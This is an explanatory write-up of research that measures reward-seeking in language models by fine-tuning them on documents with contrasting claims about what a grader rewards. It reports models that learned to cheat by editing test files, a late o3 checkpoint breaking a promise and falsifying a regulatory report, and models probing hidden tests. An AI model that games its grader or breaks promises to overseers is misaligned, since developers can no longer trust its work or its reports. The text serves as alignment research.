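The version trained to please users did worse, leaning slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the method, and have some independent evidence. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and other tests showed that this version had learned its aim least well. Its gap had also moved towards users on all four sets of tasks. Changes in the gap are more reliable than its sign. Differences between the documents about the grader and those about users might partly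 explain a positive gap in a single model, but they can't easily explain a change between versions, because the documents were the same for every version.

Højmark and colleagues ran a stronger check on two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code, which the researchers' own documents didn't mention. On the choice between one-line lists and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, a model from another company, it rose only from 2 to 15. This difference fits Redwood Research's separate report that gpt-oss-120b seemed to have absorbed its training more strongly.

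### Four checkpoints of o3

The main test used four checkpoints of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets placed the coding within a dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

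Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the first and last checkpoints, whether the other party was users, the leadership or the law. The researchers put the probability of an increase above 99.9% in each case. The gaps between the other three parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little, which helps to rule out two other explanations. If later checkpoints had become more responsive to the documents in general, all the gaps might have grown. If the leadership had merely lost influence, it should have lost ground to users and the law as well as to the grader.

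The size of the increase depended on the task. Each of the 14 sets has three comparisons between the grader and another party, 42 in all. The probability of an increase exceeded 95% in 27 of these, and in 6 of the 42 comparisons that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on a set of ordinary programming exercises, where the probability ranged from 60% to 81%. On one set of ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

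These probabilities account for chance in which responses the researchers sampled, but not for differences between training runs. The researchers fine-tuned only one copy for each combination. When they repeated one combination five times on a smaller model, the rates ranged from 82% to 86%. This is reassuring, but any two of these copies shared most of their fine-tuning documents. The four checkpoints also come from a single reinforcement learning run, so we can't tell from them how much the trend would vary if OpenAI trained o3 again.

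### Keeping a promise

Quotation marks don't matter much, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model can't finish without a tool that requires administrator rights, and a supervisor grants those rights only if the model promises never to use the tool. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They fine-tuned another on documents with these preferences reversed.

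| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap rises from about 0.7 to 4.2, so the increase isn't only due to the early rates being closer to the middle of the scale. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

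The late checkpoint broke promises 87% of the time after fine-tuning on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, but it had done so about as often before fine-tuning, so the documents did not teach it this behaviour. The opposite documents reduced the rate to 9%. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate to well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest regardless of what the grader rewarded. The 78-point gap at the late checkpoint is still evidence of sensitivity to the grader, because both copies had read about honesty. But neither rate shows how often the original model would break a promise if it held the same belief about the grader for some other reason.

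### Could something else explain the trend?

Later checkpoints mentioned the documents' contents more often in their reasoning, so the trend might reflect better recall. Among the fifth of responses with the longest reasoning on the ten sets of dilemmas, the share that mentioned the contents rose from about 1% to 11%. However, all the checkpoints answered accurately when researchers asked them directly about the documents. The gap also still grew when the researchers counted only responses that recalled a preference correctly, but that comparison included at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each set, and none on several.

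The check also counted a response if it recalled either party's preference. In one of the researchers' examples, the late checkpoint recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's. If later checkpoints tend to recall the grader's side, they could favour the grader without weighing the two parties. Some would call that a kind of reward-seeking, since the model thinks of the grader first, but it differs from knowingly choosing the grader over the developers. The late checkpoint sometimes made that choice too. In one response to the promise task, it recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests, and broke its promise.

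Another possibility is that a model with more coding practice associates style questions more with graders than with users. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is even more closely associated with code, but they have not yet run this test. They consider this explanation less likely because the gap also grew in many of the dilemmas.

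No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The researchers have released their documents, so others could try it on open models. In the comments on *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a forum version of the paper, one of the researchers said the method might stop working on more capable models, which could notice that the documents were false. A reader expected safety training to make models favour OpenAI's leadership over the grader, but noted that gpt-oss-120b, which has had safety training, still leaned towards the grader.

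### Which claim the experiment could have refuted

This run could not have refuted the general claim that training favours reward-seeking because reward-seeking scores well. If the gap had stayed flat, a defender of the claim could have said that simple habits scored just as well in this run, or that the model had not absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues warn that finding no gap in a new model might only mean that their method needed adjusting.

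The test could have refuted a narrower claim, which predicted that later checkpoints of this run would side with the grader more than earlier ones, and that the other parties would not gain in the same way. A flat or falling gap, or an equal rise for every pair, would have counted against it. The prediction was somewhat less risky than it looks, because earlier work on the same run had already found that the model reasoned more about graders as training went on. It could still have failed, since that reasoning might have had no effect on what the model did.

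The results also count against a strong form of the rival view, that reinforcement learning only strengthens habits a model follows regardless of what the grader rewards. It may be reasonable to describe finding out what the grader rewards as another habit that training reinforced, but that habit leads to the same behaviour as reward-seeking, so the two views would no longer make different predictions. The results don't contradict Turner's own claim, which was only that reward doesn't automatically become a model's goal.

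The experiment can't settle the argument about schemers either. Højmark and colleagues count a model as a reward-seeker whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A schemer that pleased its grader to avoid being modified could show the same gap as a model that only wanted reward.

It is also unclear what made the gap grow. Some graders in the run may have rewarded things the developers didn't want, which would give reward-seekers an advantage. Or following the grader may always have earned the same reward as doing what the developers intended, so that reward favoured neither, but following the grader was easier to learn. Better graders would remove the first cause but not the second.

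Researchers could test this by training some copies of a model against a flawed grader and others against a corrected one, then measuring the gap in each. Redwood Research's models provide only the flawed-grader half of this comparison. Their graders rewarded cheating and the gap grew, but there was no matching model whose grader caught the cheats.

### Reasoning about graders in other models

Reports from 2026 describe other models that reason about how they are graded. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned it. The evaluation organisation METR found that, in its tests, OpenAI's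 GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, on OpenAI's blog, Højmark and colleagues say the Anthropic findings are consistent with their trend but don't directly measure reward-seeking. A model can know that it is being graded and behave as it would have otherwise. In a more direct test, Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of being graded, and its reward fell. But Anthropic describes the changes as mainly superficial, in passages from its report quoted by a reader of the forum post. The model dropped some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.
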